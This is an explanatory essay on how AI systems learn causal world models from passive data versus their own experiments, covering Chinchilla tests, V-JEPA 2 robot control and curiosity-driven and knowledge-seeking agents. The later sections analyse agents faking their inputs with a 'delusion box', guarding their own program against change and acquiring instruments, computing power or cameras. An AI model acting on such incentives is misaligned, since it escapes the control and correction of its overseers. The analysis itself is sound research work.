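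The third main test used Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. In a text game, it earned a reward for choosing an object that was unique in one feature, either colour, shape or texture, but it wasn't told which feature counted. Chinchilla first ran three experiments. In each, it was given three identical objects, changed one feature of one of them and was told whether choosing that object earned a reward. It then had to choose among three new objects, each unique in a different feature.

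The prompt contained four example games, in which the rewarded feature was always one of the same two. The researchers then tested Chinchilla on games that rewarded the third. It succeeded when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, most reliably with both, and failed when they included neither. The ability was fragile. In one variation, the player in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the rewarded feature. That player always tested texture last, so when texture was the feature left out, the examples never showed a test of it. Chinchilla then did far worse on games that rewarded texture.

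Training didn't reward either system for gaining information. The five-variable learner experimented because its expert did, and the expert did because its programmers knew the results would be useful later. If the expert had skipped the experiments, the same loss would have penalised the learner for running them. Imitation can therefore produce a system that gathers data even though its loss has no term that rewards doing so. But imitation doesn't favour gathering more data than the expert did, even when more would improve the result.

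A network that has learned a general strategy for experimenting also has to learn how each particular system works. The program generated new causal links for every episode, so the network couldn't have learned them during training. It could learn that D affected E only when its output set D to a new value and E responded. If its outputs weren't connected to the variables, the same network would still propose sensible experiments, but it would learn nothing from them because they wouldn't be carried out.

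Some later work trains models directly to choose experiments. *ACE* teaches a language model to choose interventions using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred of two outputs more likely. Depending on how the preferences are set, this training can favour useful experiments that no expert has run. Unlike imitation, it can therefore encourage a model to gather data.

### What capable agents must have learned

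Richens and Everitt instead start with a system that already makes good decisions and work out what it must know about causes. In the earlier umbrella example, the agent loses 3 units by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting soaked. Suppose it rains only when there is a weather front, and a front brings rain with probability p. Someone who controls the weather creates a front with probability α and tells the agent what α is. The best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever 10αp is more than 3. If an agent following this policy starts carrying it once α exceeds 0.5, then p must be 0.6. An observer can therefore calculate the effect of a front from the agent's behaviour alone.

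Richens and Everitt extend this method to interventions on every variable that affects the agent's score. They prove that, for almost all tasks of this type, the best policies determine the complete causal graph and its probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best score, the observer can still recover an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak links may be missing.

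A system needs a causal model when it has to do well under many interventions. Levine gives the example of a thermostat, which controls the temperature under normal conditions without any model of what its switch does. If someone wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it switches on the air conditioner when the room gets cold and makes the room colder.

If the data used in passive training don't determine the causal links, no method can guarantee good performance across all these interventions without further assumptions. A program that has seen only the motor log might predict vibration perfectly but fail once engineers install a heater.

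Their proof covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't change the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work on robust agents whose decisions do affect it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study a different ability: reaching goals that take several steps. They show that such an agent's behaviour determines the probability P of each transition from one state to the next under each action. If the agent can handle goals with n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

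√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with P = 0.5, the probability recovered from an agent that is optimal at goals with 51 steps is off by at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the maximum error rises to about 0.14. In the paper's experiments, agents learned from records of random actions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

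An agent that only needs to get its next step right can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities. Reaching long-term goals also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to altered environments. If an agent's actions affect both the temperature and the vibration of the motor, it can plan using each action's combined effect on them, without knowing whether heat causes vibration or the reverse. If someone changes the mechanism that produces the heat or the vibration, the agent needs to know which one causes the other.

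*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the assumptions further. The agent may choose at random between actions and needs to do well only on average across a set of test goals. Its behaviour still reveals approximately what each action does, provided that choosing an action amounts to an intervention. The behaviour does not generally reveal answers at the level of imagining, such as what would have happened yesterday under a different action. The paper also shows that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs a memory that distinguishes histories with different likely futures.

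These theorems show that certain kinds of competence require a world model. They do not imply that a system with a world model must pursue goals. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function, but someone still has to supply the utility function and use the model to search for a policy. A model of the motor can predict how much the motor will vibrate at each temperature without containing any preference for a quiet motor over a loud one.

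They also use the word "agent" for more than systems that select outputs for their effects. The term includes programs that classify images or predict numbers, as long as they have a score and adapt well to interventions. A pure predictor could therefore contain an accurate causal model. The theorems also don't establish how a system uses its model. Richens and colleagues note that the model is implicit in the agent's behaviour, and that the agent may or may not plan with it.

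A scaffold could supply the missing parts, for example by applying the heater setting with the lowest predicted vibration. If the scaffold instead chose the setting with the most uncertain prediction, it would be running experiments.

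## World models trained on video

Video is the most plentiful passive record of the physical world. It shows cups falling, doors opening and people cooking, but it rarely includes the forces or commands that cause the movement. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the resulting gap between passive prediction and control, which is another form of the difference between seeing and doing.

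*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a small amount of action data can close this gap. Researchers at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, added less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and used the model to control robot arms in two laboratories.

### Filling in missing parts of a video

In the first stage, the training program cuts a short clip into blocks, each covering two frames and a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and removes some of them. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into lists of numbers, or representations. A second network, the predictor, takes these and the positions of the missing blocks, and outputs a representation for each missing block. A third network, the target encoder, processes the complete clip and supplies the right answers. If x is the clip with blocks missing, y the complete clip and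 m the missing positions, the loss is

‖P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where P is the predictor, E the encoder and Ē the target encoder. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, counted only over the missing blocks. Training adjusts E and P to reduce this sum. The settings of Ē are a moving average of the encoder's, so it follows E with a delay.

A program that predicted pixels would have to guess the position of every blade of grass in a field. A representation can leave out such details and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. But the encoder could leave out everything by outputting the same numbers for every clip, in which case the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), a paper on V-JEPA 2's successor, calls this representation collapse. V-JEPA 2's training guards against it by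 never adjusting the target encoder directly to reduce the loss.

The videos didn't need action labels, because the missing blocks provide the training targets. But people still selected the data. Most of the footage came from YouTube, and the researchers filtered the largest YouTube source by searching for scenes that resembled those in four smaller collections of human activity videos. They also set by hand how often each source appeared in training. In a comparison using only that YouTube source, filtering raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.4 points.

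The finished model was good at anticipating what people would do. The researchers trained a small extra network on labelled kitchen videos to predict the action that would begin one second later. The right action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. But the model had no input for an action, so it couldn't predict what would happen if a robot moved its arm to the left.

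### Sixty-two hours of robot recordings

The action data came from Droid, a public dataset of people steering a robot arm by remote control. Assran and colleagues used about 23,000 recordings, including failed attempts, without any information about what the task was or whether the attempt succeeded. They kept the video encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters. It takes the frames so far, the arm's position and its next movement, and outputs the representation of the next frame. Each movement is seven numbers giving the changes in the hand's position, its orientation and the opening of the gripper.

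A person gives the robot a picture of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup. A planning program samples 800 possible movements and uses the model to predict the representation each would produce. It keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the representation of the goal, samples again around those, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the resulting movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planning starts again. The program took 16 seconds to choose each movement.

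The researchers collected no training data in either laboratory. For comparison they used Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot actions, after training it further on the whole of Droid. The table gives success rates over ten trials in each laboratory:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with the new predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
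| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

With so few trials, the rates are rough. For example, the robot picked up and placed the box in 65% of trials, but grasped it in only 25% of trials in the separate grasping test. For picking and placing, a person had to supply pictures of two intermediate stages, because the model's errors build up over long predictions and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The system was also sensitive to camera position. When the robot's base was out of view, the image didn't show which direction was "left" for the arm. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

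Mur-Labadia and colleagues improved the representation by also applying the loss to the visible blocks, which helped the model encode depth more accurately. In ten trials per task, success at grasping a cup rose from 60% to 70%, and to 80% with planning eight steps ahead. Success at picking and placing stayed at 80%. In the remaining failures, the gripper closed too soon or opened slightly while moving the cup and dropped it.

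### Inferring actions that nobody recorded

Another approach is to infer the actions from the video itself. The 11-billion-parameter model in *Genie* (2024) turns a picture into a playable world, although it was trained on internet videos without action labels. In such a system, one network takes two consecutive frames and outputs a short code, and another predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. In the notation of *CLAW* (2026), a more recent system of this kind, the first network computes the code z from the observations oᵢ and oᵢ₊₁, and the second models P(oᵢ₊₁ | oᵢ, z) instead of P(oᵢ₊₁ | oᵢ, a), where a is the real action.

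The code is too short to contain the whole later frame, so training favours using it for whatever can't be predicted from the earlier frame. In a platform game, this is mostly whether the character moved left, moved right or jumped. When a person plays, they choose the code themselves, and the second network generates the next frame.

A code inferred in this way describes a change, but not necessarily one that anyone can cause. If a car happens to pass whenever somebody in the videos opens a door, the code may represent both events. *Olaf-World* (2026) notes that these models are sensitive to such distractions, and that the same code can have different meanings in different environments. To control a real machine, someone also has to map its commands to the codes. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) did this by training a small controller on known actions, and its model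 then solved planning tasks about as well as models trained with action labels from the start. So inferring actions reduces the labelled data a system needs, but a robot still needs some.

### How much action data newer systems use

Google's Genie 4, announced in October, is among the most advanced video world models in late 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as a simulator that people can steer in real time, with sound and more realistic physics. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that only selected testers had access at launch. The first Genie shows that a simulator like this can work without action labels, but Google may have trained Genie 4 differently.

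NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), a leading open model, used 61,300 hours of data with actions, roughly a thousand times as much as V-JEPA 2. Only 5,400 of those hours came from robots. Another 41,300 were first-person recordings of people, 10,000 were of driving and 4,600 were of camera movements. Many of these "actions" are measured changes in the position of a head, wrist or vehicle, not commands sent to a machine. A version trained further on Droid ranked first among robot controllers on the RoboArena benchmark when NVIDIA wrote its report.

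These systems differ in too many ways for us to tell what the video contributed. V-JEPA 2 did better than an earlier Cosmos model that had trained on 20 million hours of video and then on Droid, so the quantity of video can't be the only factor. *ZimaBlue* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, on robot tasks that were not in its training data. The system succeeded in 36.1% of trials with 300 hours of recordings from the robot being tested, and in 46.1% with 6,000 hours from several kinds of robot. Pretraining on 60,000 hours of mostly first-person video raised this to 66.9%, and 120,000 hours raised it to 77.8%. Passive video added more than the extra robot data in this experiment, although there was also far more of it.

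### Is it the prediction that helps?

More video also means more training, which can improve a system for reasons unrelated to what it learns about the world. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) examined this in agents based on language models. Its main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters in two text games, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (science).

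In the method under test, the model receives the current observation and an action, predicts the next observation, and earns a reward for a prediction close to the true one. For comparison, Che and colleagues replaced each true observation with a real one from a different moment in the data. After "open the microwave", for instance, the model might earn its reward for describing a shelf. In a further condition, a coin flip determined the reward. The results for ALFWorld, when the agent received a list of permitted actions, were:

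| Training | Correct predictions | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on the wrong observations made the model much worse at predicting, but it still kept nearly all of the improvement in choosing actions. When the agent had to come up with its own actions instead of picking from a list, the version trained on the wrong observations succeeded on 14.5% of single attempts, compared with 9.0% for the correctly trained version. All the trained versions compared more possible actions before choosing and got stuck less often. The share of steps spent repeating the same cycle of actions fell from 25% to about 2% or 3% in the three versions in the table.

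Better performance after training on prediction is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned a better world model, so researchers have to measure the predictions separately. The audit doesn't show that accurate predictions are useless, because its agents never had to search through predicted outcomes. The planner in V-JEPA 2 chooses every movement by comparing predicted outcomes, so wrong predictions would send the arm to the wrong place. Che and colleagues also cite a Rubik's Cube experiment by Gupta and colleagues (2025), in which models with more accurate internal representations of the cube gained more from later training. A similar control for video, such as pretraining ZimaBlue on mismatched future frames, would show how much of ZimaBlue's improvement depends on learning what really happens next.

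### Kittens in a carousel

A much older experiment on animals also gives reason to doubt that watching is enough. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and a mechanical linkage moved the other along with it, so that both received equivalent visual stimulation. After eight weeks, Held and Hein tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has an apparent drop on one side and a shallow step on the other. Only the kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

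Hein, Held and a colleague strengthened the case in 1970 by having the same kitten alternate between walking with one eye open and riding with the other open. The kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking but failed with the other, so a general fear of moving couldn't explain the failure.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the original result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues tested whether the passive kittens had just paid less attention. Among kittens that couldn't walk, some watched toy cars race on a track, and others could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to distinguish depth without walking. This undermines the conclusion that walking is necessary, but a kitten that drives a cart or turns its head to follow a car isn't a fully passive learner.

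The passive kitten also differed from the active one in two ways: it didn't choose its movements, and what it saw didn't match any commands to its own legs. V-JEPA 2 separates these differences. Human operators chose the robot arm's movements, but the predictor's data matched every movement with the change that followed. That was enough for the predictor to learn roughly what the arm's movements do. For a machine, at least, having actions in the data seems to matter more than having performed them.

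### What the outputs can affect

Whether passive video produces a good model is a separate question from whether training gives that model any reason to seek more video. For V-JEPA 2, the answer to the second question is fairly clearly no, because the model's outputs don't affect which clips come next. The collection is fixed, and the researchers set the sampling proportions. The outputs are predicted representations, which the training program compares with the targets to compute a loss. It uses this loss to adjust the encoder and the predictor. Since the target encoder follows the encoder, the outputs also influence later targets.

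The model's influence on its later targets is a feedback loop. Collapse occurs when the model reaches a low loss through this loop, by making its own targets easier to predict. This pushes the model to discard information rather than gather it, since a collapsed encoder would have no errors even if it never received another video. Researchers have also trained similar models with a frozen target encoder, which removes the loop.

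No output can bring in another clip during a training run, so training can't favour an output for doing so. It was the researchers who sought more data. They expanded the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos and images and found that average accuracy rose by about a point. Test scores like these also depend on a model's outputs, so one training run could influence the next through them. But the model would have to produce scores that made more data look worthwhile, and nothing in the loss rewards that.

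With the planner attached, the system is an agent, but it doesn't choose movements to gather information that could improve its later choices. The planner compares movements only by how close their predicted results are to the goal picture, so a movement that only gave the camera a clearer view of the cup would get no credit. The new pictures guide the next movement but don't change the model's settings. For the robot to seek out data that improve its model, its designers would have to let it learn from its own recordings and reward it for finding informative ones, as designers of curiosity-driven agents do.

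## Agents rewarded for curiosity

A robot that learns from its own recordings has to choose what to record. Designers usually train such choices by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward for each result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy. In most systems the reward comes from a task, such as scoring points in a game. A curiosity reward comes from the agent's own learning, so the agent gets the most reward by choosing actions that produce informative data.

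An agent rewarded for curiosity has an incentive to gather data because its designers gave it one. It may also have incentives to protect itself and to acquire instruments and computing power. The strength of these further incentives depends on how the designers measure learning and how far ahead the agent plans.

### Three measures of learning

The simplest measure is prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe after an action, and its reward is the size of the mistake. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, calculate it as

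r = (η/2) ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

where φ is a list of numbers representing the next observation, φ̂ is the agent's prediction of that list, and η sets the scale. The agent also trains its predictor on each new observation, so a place earns less reward as its behaviour becomes predictable. If the prediction is a probability p for what then happened, a common measure of error is the surprise, −log₂ p, in bits.

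Learning progress rewards improvement instead of error. Pathak and colleagues credit the idea to a 1991 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, gives a version that amounts to

r = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

where θ_old and θ_new are the model's settings before and after an update, and L is the total surprise over the next H observations. The reward is positive if the update made the model better at predicting what came next.

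Information gain requires the agent to keep a list of hypotheses about the world, with a probability w(ν) for each hypothesis ν. In a simplified form of the formula that Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use, the gain from an observation o is

IG = Σ w(ν | o) log₂ [ w(ν | o) / w(ν) ]

with the sum running over all hypotheses. It measures how far the observation has moved the probabilities. Unlike the decision-maker in Good's theorem, an agent rewarded for information gain has a reason to read a barometer even if the reading can't change any decision.

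### Coins and televisions

The three measures differ most when the world contains noise. Suppose the agent can toss a coin it knows to be fair. Every toss carries 1 bit of surprise, because −log₂ 0.5 = 1, but learning progress and information gain are both zero, because the agent has nothing to learn from the toss.

A second coin has an unknown bias (its probability of heads), with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first toss again carries 1 bit of surprise. Averaged over the possible biases, 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, of that surprise would remain even if the agent knew the bias. The other 0.28 bits are the information the toss gives about the bias. If the coin lands heads, the agent's probability of heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and its expected surprise at that toss falls from 1 bit to 0.92. With H = 1, the expected learning progress is therefore 0.08 bits.

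| Average reward, in bits | Fair coin, any toss | Unknown coin, first toss | Unknown coin, 100th toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Learning progress (H = 1) | 0 | 0.08 | less than 0.0001 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.28 | 0.007 |

An agent rewarded for surprise could keep tossing the fair coin forever. If it were rewarded for information gain instead, it would never toss that coin. It would toss the other coin, learning less each time, and leave it as soon as it could learn more from something else.

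This is usually called the noisy-television problem. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent watches a screen of white noise, on which every picture is new and no pixel is predictable. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues used prediction error despite this problem because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They tried to filter out the noise instead. They trained a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, and used that network's internal representation as φ. The representation has to capture what the agent's actions change, but it can omit things they don't affect, such as leaves blowing in the wind.

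### Curiosity in games

Pathak and colleagues tested this reward in a nine-room maze, based on the game Doom, where the only point came from finding a vest. They ran each method only three times with the agent starting 350 steps from the vest. The full method found the vest in two runs. The same learning algorithm without curiosity never found it, and neither did a version that predicted raw pixels. In a test with a closer starting point, the researchers covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The full method still scored perfectly, but the pixel version did much worse than it had without the noise.

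They also trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. without giving it any points. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. According to the researchers, it learned this because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable. The agent never got past a pit at 38% of the level, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. When an agent trained on the first level was trained further on the third, its average distance fell from 319 to 98. It kept reaching a point it couldn't pass, and once everything before that point had become predictable, it got almost no reward and its policy deteriorated.

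*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) extended such tests to 54 environments, with curiosity as the only reward. In Breakout, where a player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated the longer the player survives, so curious agents learned to keep the ball in play and their scores rose. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. But in a few games, curious agents scored worse than agents that acted at random, because exploring did little to earn points.

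In the study, the researchers removed the signal that a game had ended, so that dying was just another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". Agents still learned to avoid it, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. If death had led to an unfamiliar scene each time, the same reward would have favoured dying.

The study also put a television in a maze and let the agent press a button to switch to a random channel. Ignoring whatever the agent doesn't control can't solve this version of the problem, because the agent controls when the picture changes. The agent could keep getting rewards by changing channels without exploring any further.

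Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues published in 2020, dealt with noise by training several predictors on the same data and rewarding the agent for reaching situations where their predictions differed. Predictors trained on enough tosses of a fair coin all give heads a probability of about 50%, so the agent gets no reward for watching the coin. The system also used its world model to search for such situations before acting, whereas the earlier agents learned only from surprises that had already happened. After exploring without a task, it could learn control tasks from images almost as well as a system trained with the task's rewards throughout.

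Researchers have since added curiosity rewards to the training of language models. Dai and colleagues' *CDE* (2025) trains a model on mathematical problems, with one bonus for correct answers to which the model had assigned a low probability and another for answers on which its internal estimates of value differ. This raised scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, by about three points. The model explores only the answers it can generate to problems that people have chosen, so this curiosity gives it much less reason to influence the world than a robot would have. Language models that set their own tasks also influence which problems they train on.

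The game-playing agents combine a predictor much like the passive ones with a separate policy that gathers data. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce its error on whatever data arrive, and adjusts the policy to find data on which that error is large. The predictor's errors affect which data come next because they determine the policy's reward, but training never rewards the predictor for making errors that attract useful data. Removing the policy leaves an ordinary predictor that learned from an unusual dataset.

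### Knowledge-seeking agents

The experiments show what curious agents do with limited models and planning, but theorists have also studied an ideal agent that plans perfectly. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed this agent, which needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It starts with a list of every world that a computer program could simulate, and typically gives worlds with shorter programs a higher probability. No real computer could run it, but programmers can build approximations for small worlds.

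The first version assumes a world without randomness. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define its utility after a history h of actions and observations as

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the programs consistent with h. Only the value at a set number of steps in the future counts. The agent therefore acts so as to have ruled out as much as possible by that date. For example, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely worlds, which differ only in which of ten lamps are on. Looking at one lamp rules out half of them and lowers ρ from 1 to 0.5. After a look at all ten, ρ is 1/1,024.

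Noise can also make a history improbable, so in a random world this agent has the same weakness as one rewarded for surprise. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter demonstrated this in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, using a small maze with a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. In one set of tests, the agents were uncertain only about the dispenser's location. Once agents of the first kind had found it, its rewards were the only unpredictable thing left, so they stayed beside it.

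*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced the objective with expected information gain. The resulting agent doesn't treat noise as information. In the maze, it ignored the dispenser's payouts and kept exploring. In one run where it was also uncertain about the layout, it discovered more than 90% of the maze within 440 steps.

Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. Cohen and colleagues explain the idea behind a similar proof for their own agent. If the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, it can gain only a finite amount of information, which is 10 bits in the example with the lamps. The expected gain from the best available plan must therefore shrink towards zero. Once it is close to zero, all the hypotheses that still have a substantial probability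 must make nearly the same predictions about every plan, since trying a plan they disagreed about would be informative.

A passive learner has no such guarantee. The taxi network trained on shortest routes did not learn many streets because no taxi in its data used them. A knowledge-seeking agent would have driven down those streets, and it would have run the heater to find out whether heat causes vibration. However, the theorem covers only worlds on the agent's initial list, and a real agent can neither list every computable world nor plan perfectly.

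### Real observations and faked ones

An agent that controls its own inputs might get a high score by faking them. Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box", which lets the agent replace its sensor readings with the output of any program it writes. They argue that an agent rewarded through its inputs would set the box to show the maximum reward. An agent whose utility is the number of correct predictions would make the box produce something predictable, and would no longer observe the world.

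The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from this. Suppose it has the box in the world of the ten lamps and programs it to show all ten switched on. The agent would see the same fake picture in all 1,024 possible worlds, so the picture rules out none of them and ρ stays at 1. Looking at the real lamps lowers ρ to 1/1,024. An agent rewarded for correct predictions earns more from the fake picture, where it gets all ten lamps right, than from the real lamps, where it gets only about five right.

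Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally, and their argument depends on the agent being able to predict what the box will show. If the box could generate random pictures, the 2011 agent would have a reason to use it, just as it had a reason to stay beside the dispenser. An agent rewarded for information gain would not have that reason, because random pictures don't help it distinguish one world from another.

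They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Their argument supports this only with regard to self-deception. An agent that can't satisfy its objective with fake data has more reason to act on the real world, and anyone who restricts its experiments reduces what it can learn.

### Survival, instruments and computing power

A destroyed agent learns nothing more, so survival is worth as much to a knowledge-seeking agent as the information it could still gain. For example, suppose 20 safe observations would provide 0.5 bits each, and pulling a lever would provide 1 bit but has a 20% chance of destroying the agent just afterwards. If the agent pulls the lever first, it can expect 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 bits. If it makes the safe observations first, it can expect 11 bits. A patient agent therefore avoids the lever until it has collected the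 10 safe bits, then pulls it because there is no other information left to gain.

This agrees with Orseau and colleagues' result that their agent avoids actions leading to traps it can't escape. Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion for an agent whose program the environment can rewrite. The agent has to prevent changes to its program to keep choosing informative actions, but an intact program isn't enough for a high score. By contrast, they argue that under certain conditions a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward at every step and can lose only its ability to continue.

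Better instruments can increase what an agent learns from each observation. Csaky argues that curiosity pushes an agent to expand its capabilities generally. If its sensors, memory, ability to act or computing power limit its learning, it should improve whichever of these would most increase its future learning. In Csaky's formula, the agent maximises its total learning progress minus penalties for observing, acting, computing and storing memories, so it should stop making improvements when they add more to the penalties than to learning progress. The paper proposes experiments but reports none. An agent that never improved its sensors or controls despite clear benefits would be evidence against the paper's prediction.

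Whether a curious agent benefits from more computing power depends on how its reward is measured. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent already draws every conclusion that its evidence supports, so a faster computer would be useless to it. Learning progress measures what the actual model learns, so the reward rises if twice as much computation lets an update extract more from the same recording. A real agent rewarded for information gain can also benefit from more computation, because it has to approximate both its probabilities and its plans.

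### When exploration never ends

Agents that combine curiosity with an ordinary reward can face a greater danger than the patient agent with the lever. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are guaranteed to eventually become optimal in any computable world. "Optimal" means doing as well as possible from the agent's current position, so even an agent stuck in a trap can be optimal.

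Suppose such an agent has pulled a red lever 50 times without benefit. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has observed so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st pull. To meet the guarantee in that world, the agent has to pull again. If the 51st pull does nothing, the same argument applies to the 52nd. The agent therefore pulls the lever infinitely often, though it can do so more and more rarely. If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 pulls is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

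Cohen and colleagues prove this for every computable course of action and every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. With probability 1, any given event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. They call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because an agent with normal abilities in the real world could. The proof assumes that the true world never offers rewards that stay close to the maximum forever, but the conclusion holds for the known agents of this type without that assumption. One of these agents, which Cohen and colleagues designed in 2019, explores by seeking information gain.

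An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 at every step afterwards, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Trying the risky action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the safe one. If the risky action fails at step 100, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most about 0.46. An agent that maximises expected reward then stops exploring, even though it may be missing a higher reward.

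The paper also proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by doing so. The paper proves that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero. Such an agent still gets new data but never has to devise its own experiments, so the safety of its exploration depends on the mentor.

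### Dark rooms

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes both perception and action as ways to reduce surprise. This seems to imply that an animal should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in it. The agent that used the delusion box to make its inputs predictable does much the same thing.

Levine sets out the standard answers, which are two terms in the score that the agent tries to minimise:

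F(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The first term measures how surprising the expected observations xₜ would be under a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. The second term subtracts the information each observation is expected to provide about the hidden state zₜ. Lower scores are better. Suppose an animal's goal distribution puts 0.9 on being fed and 0.1 on being hungry. In the dark room it is always hungry, so it scores 3.3 bits per step. If it finds food half the time by searching, it averages about 1.7 bits, and less if the search also shows where food tends to be. The animal therefore leaves the room.

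The dark-room objection applies to an agent whose only goal is accuracy over all its future forecasts, since a more predictable world would make those forecasts more accurate. A curious agent instead has a reason to look for what it can't yet predict, so it still has an incentive to influence what it observes.

### One step or many

A simple calculation partly supports the idea that an agent that values only the information from its next observation is much safer than one that plans for years. Suppose an agent's telescope provides 0.1 bits a day. The agent could instead spend ten days building a better one, learning nothing during that time, and then gain 1 bit a day. Over T days, the old telescope provides 0.1T bits and the new one T − 10, so building is worthwhile if the agent plans at least 12 days ahead. An agent that plans one day ahead never starts, because it would lose 0.1 bits on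 the first day of building. The same reasoning applies to earning money for equipment or guarding against a distant threat.

The amount left to learn also limits this pressure. If only 2 bits remain, the old telescope provides them in 20 days, so an agent that counts only what it will know after a year has no reason to build a new one.

A short horizon offers less protection against harmful actions that bring an immediate reward. In the dangerous lever example, the one-step agent pulls the lever first, because 1 bit is more than 0.5, whereas the patient agent waits. A one-step agent would also seize control of a thousand cameras if it could do so in a single action.

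A one-step agent also learns badly when information takes several steps to reach. With the four-digit combination lock, a complete code offers about 0.0015 bits, but no single digit reveals anything, so the agent has no reason to enter the first. Designers who want a thorough explorer therefore have a reason to allow longer plans, as Cohen and colleagues did in 2019. Their agent considers "expeditions" of every length. At each step, its probability of following a particular expedition of m steps is at most 1/(m²(m + 1)), which is 1/2 for one step and 1/1,100 for ten, so long expeditions are possible but rare.

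An agent can look ahead even when its reward is calculated one step at a time. Pathak and colleagues reward each prediction error separately, but they train the policy to maximise the sum of rewards over time. Dodging an enemy could therefore earn reward through the new scenes that followed. Similarly, Levine describes the active inference agent as valuing information one step ahead, but the score adds up these values over the whole plan, so a plan that starts with fetching a better instrument can score higher.

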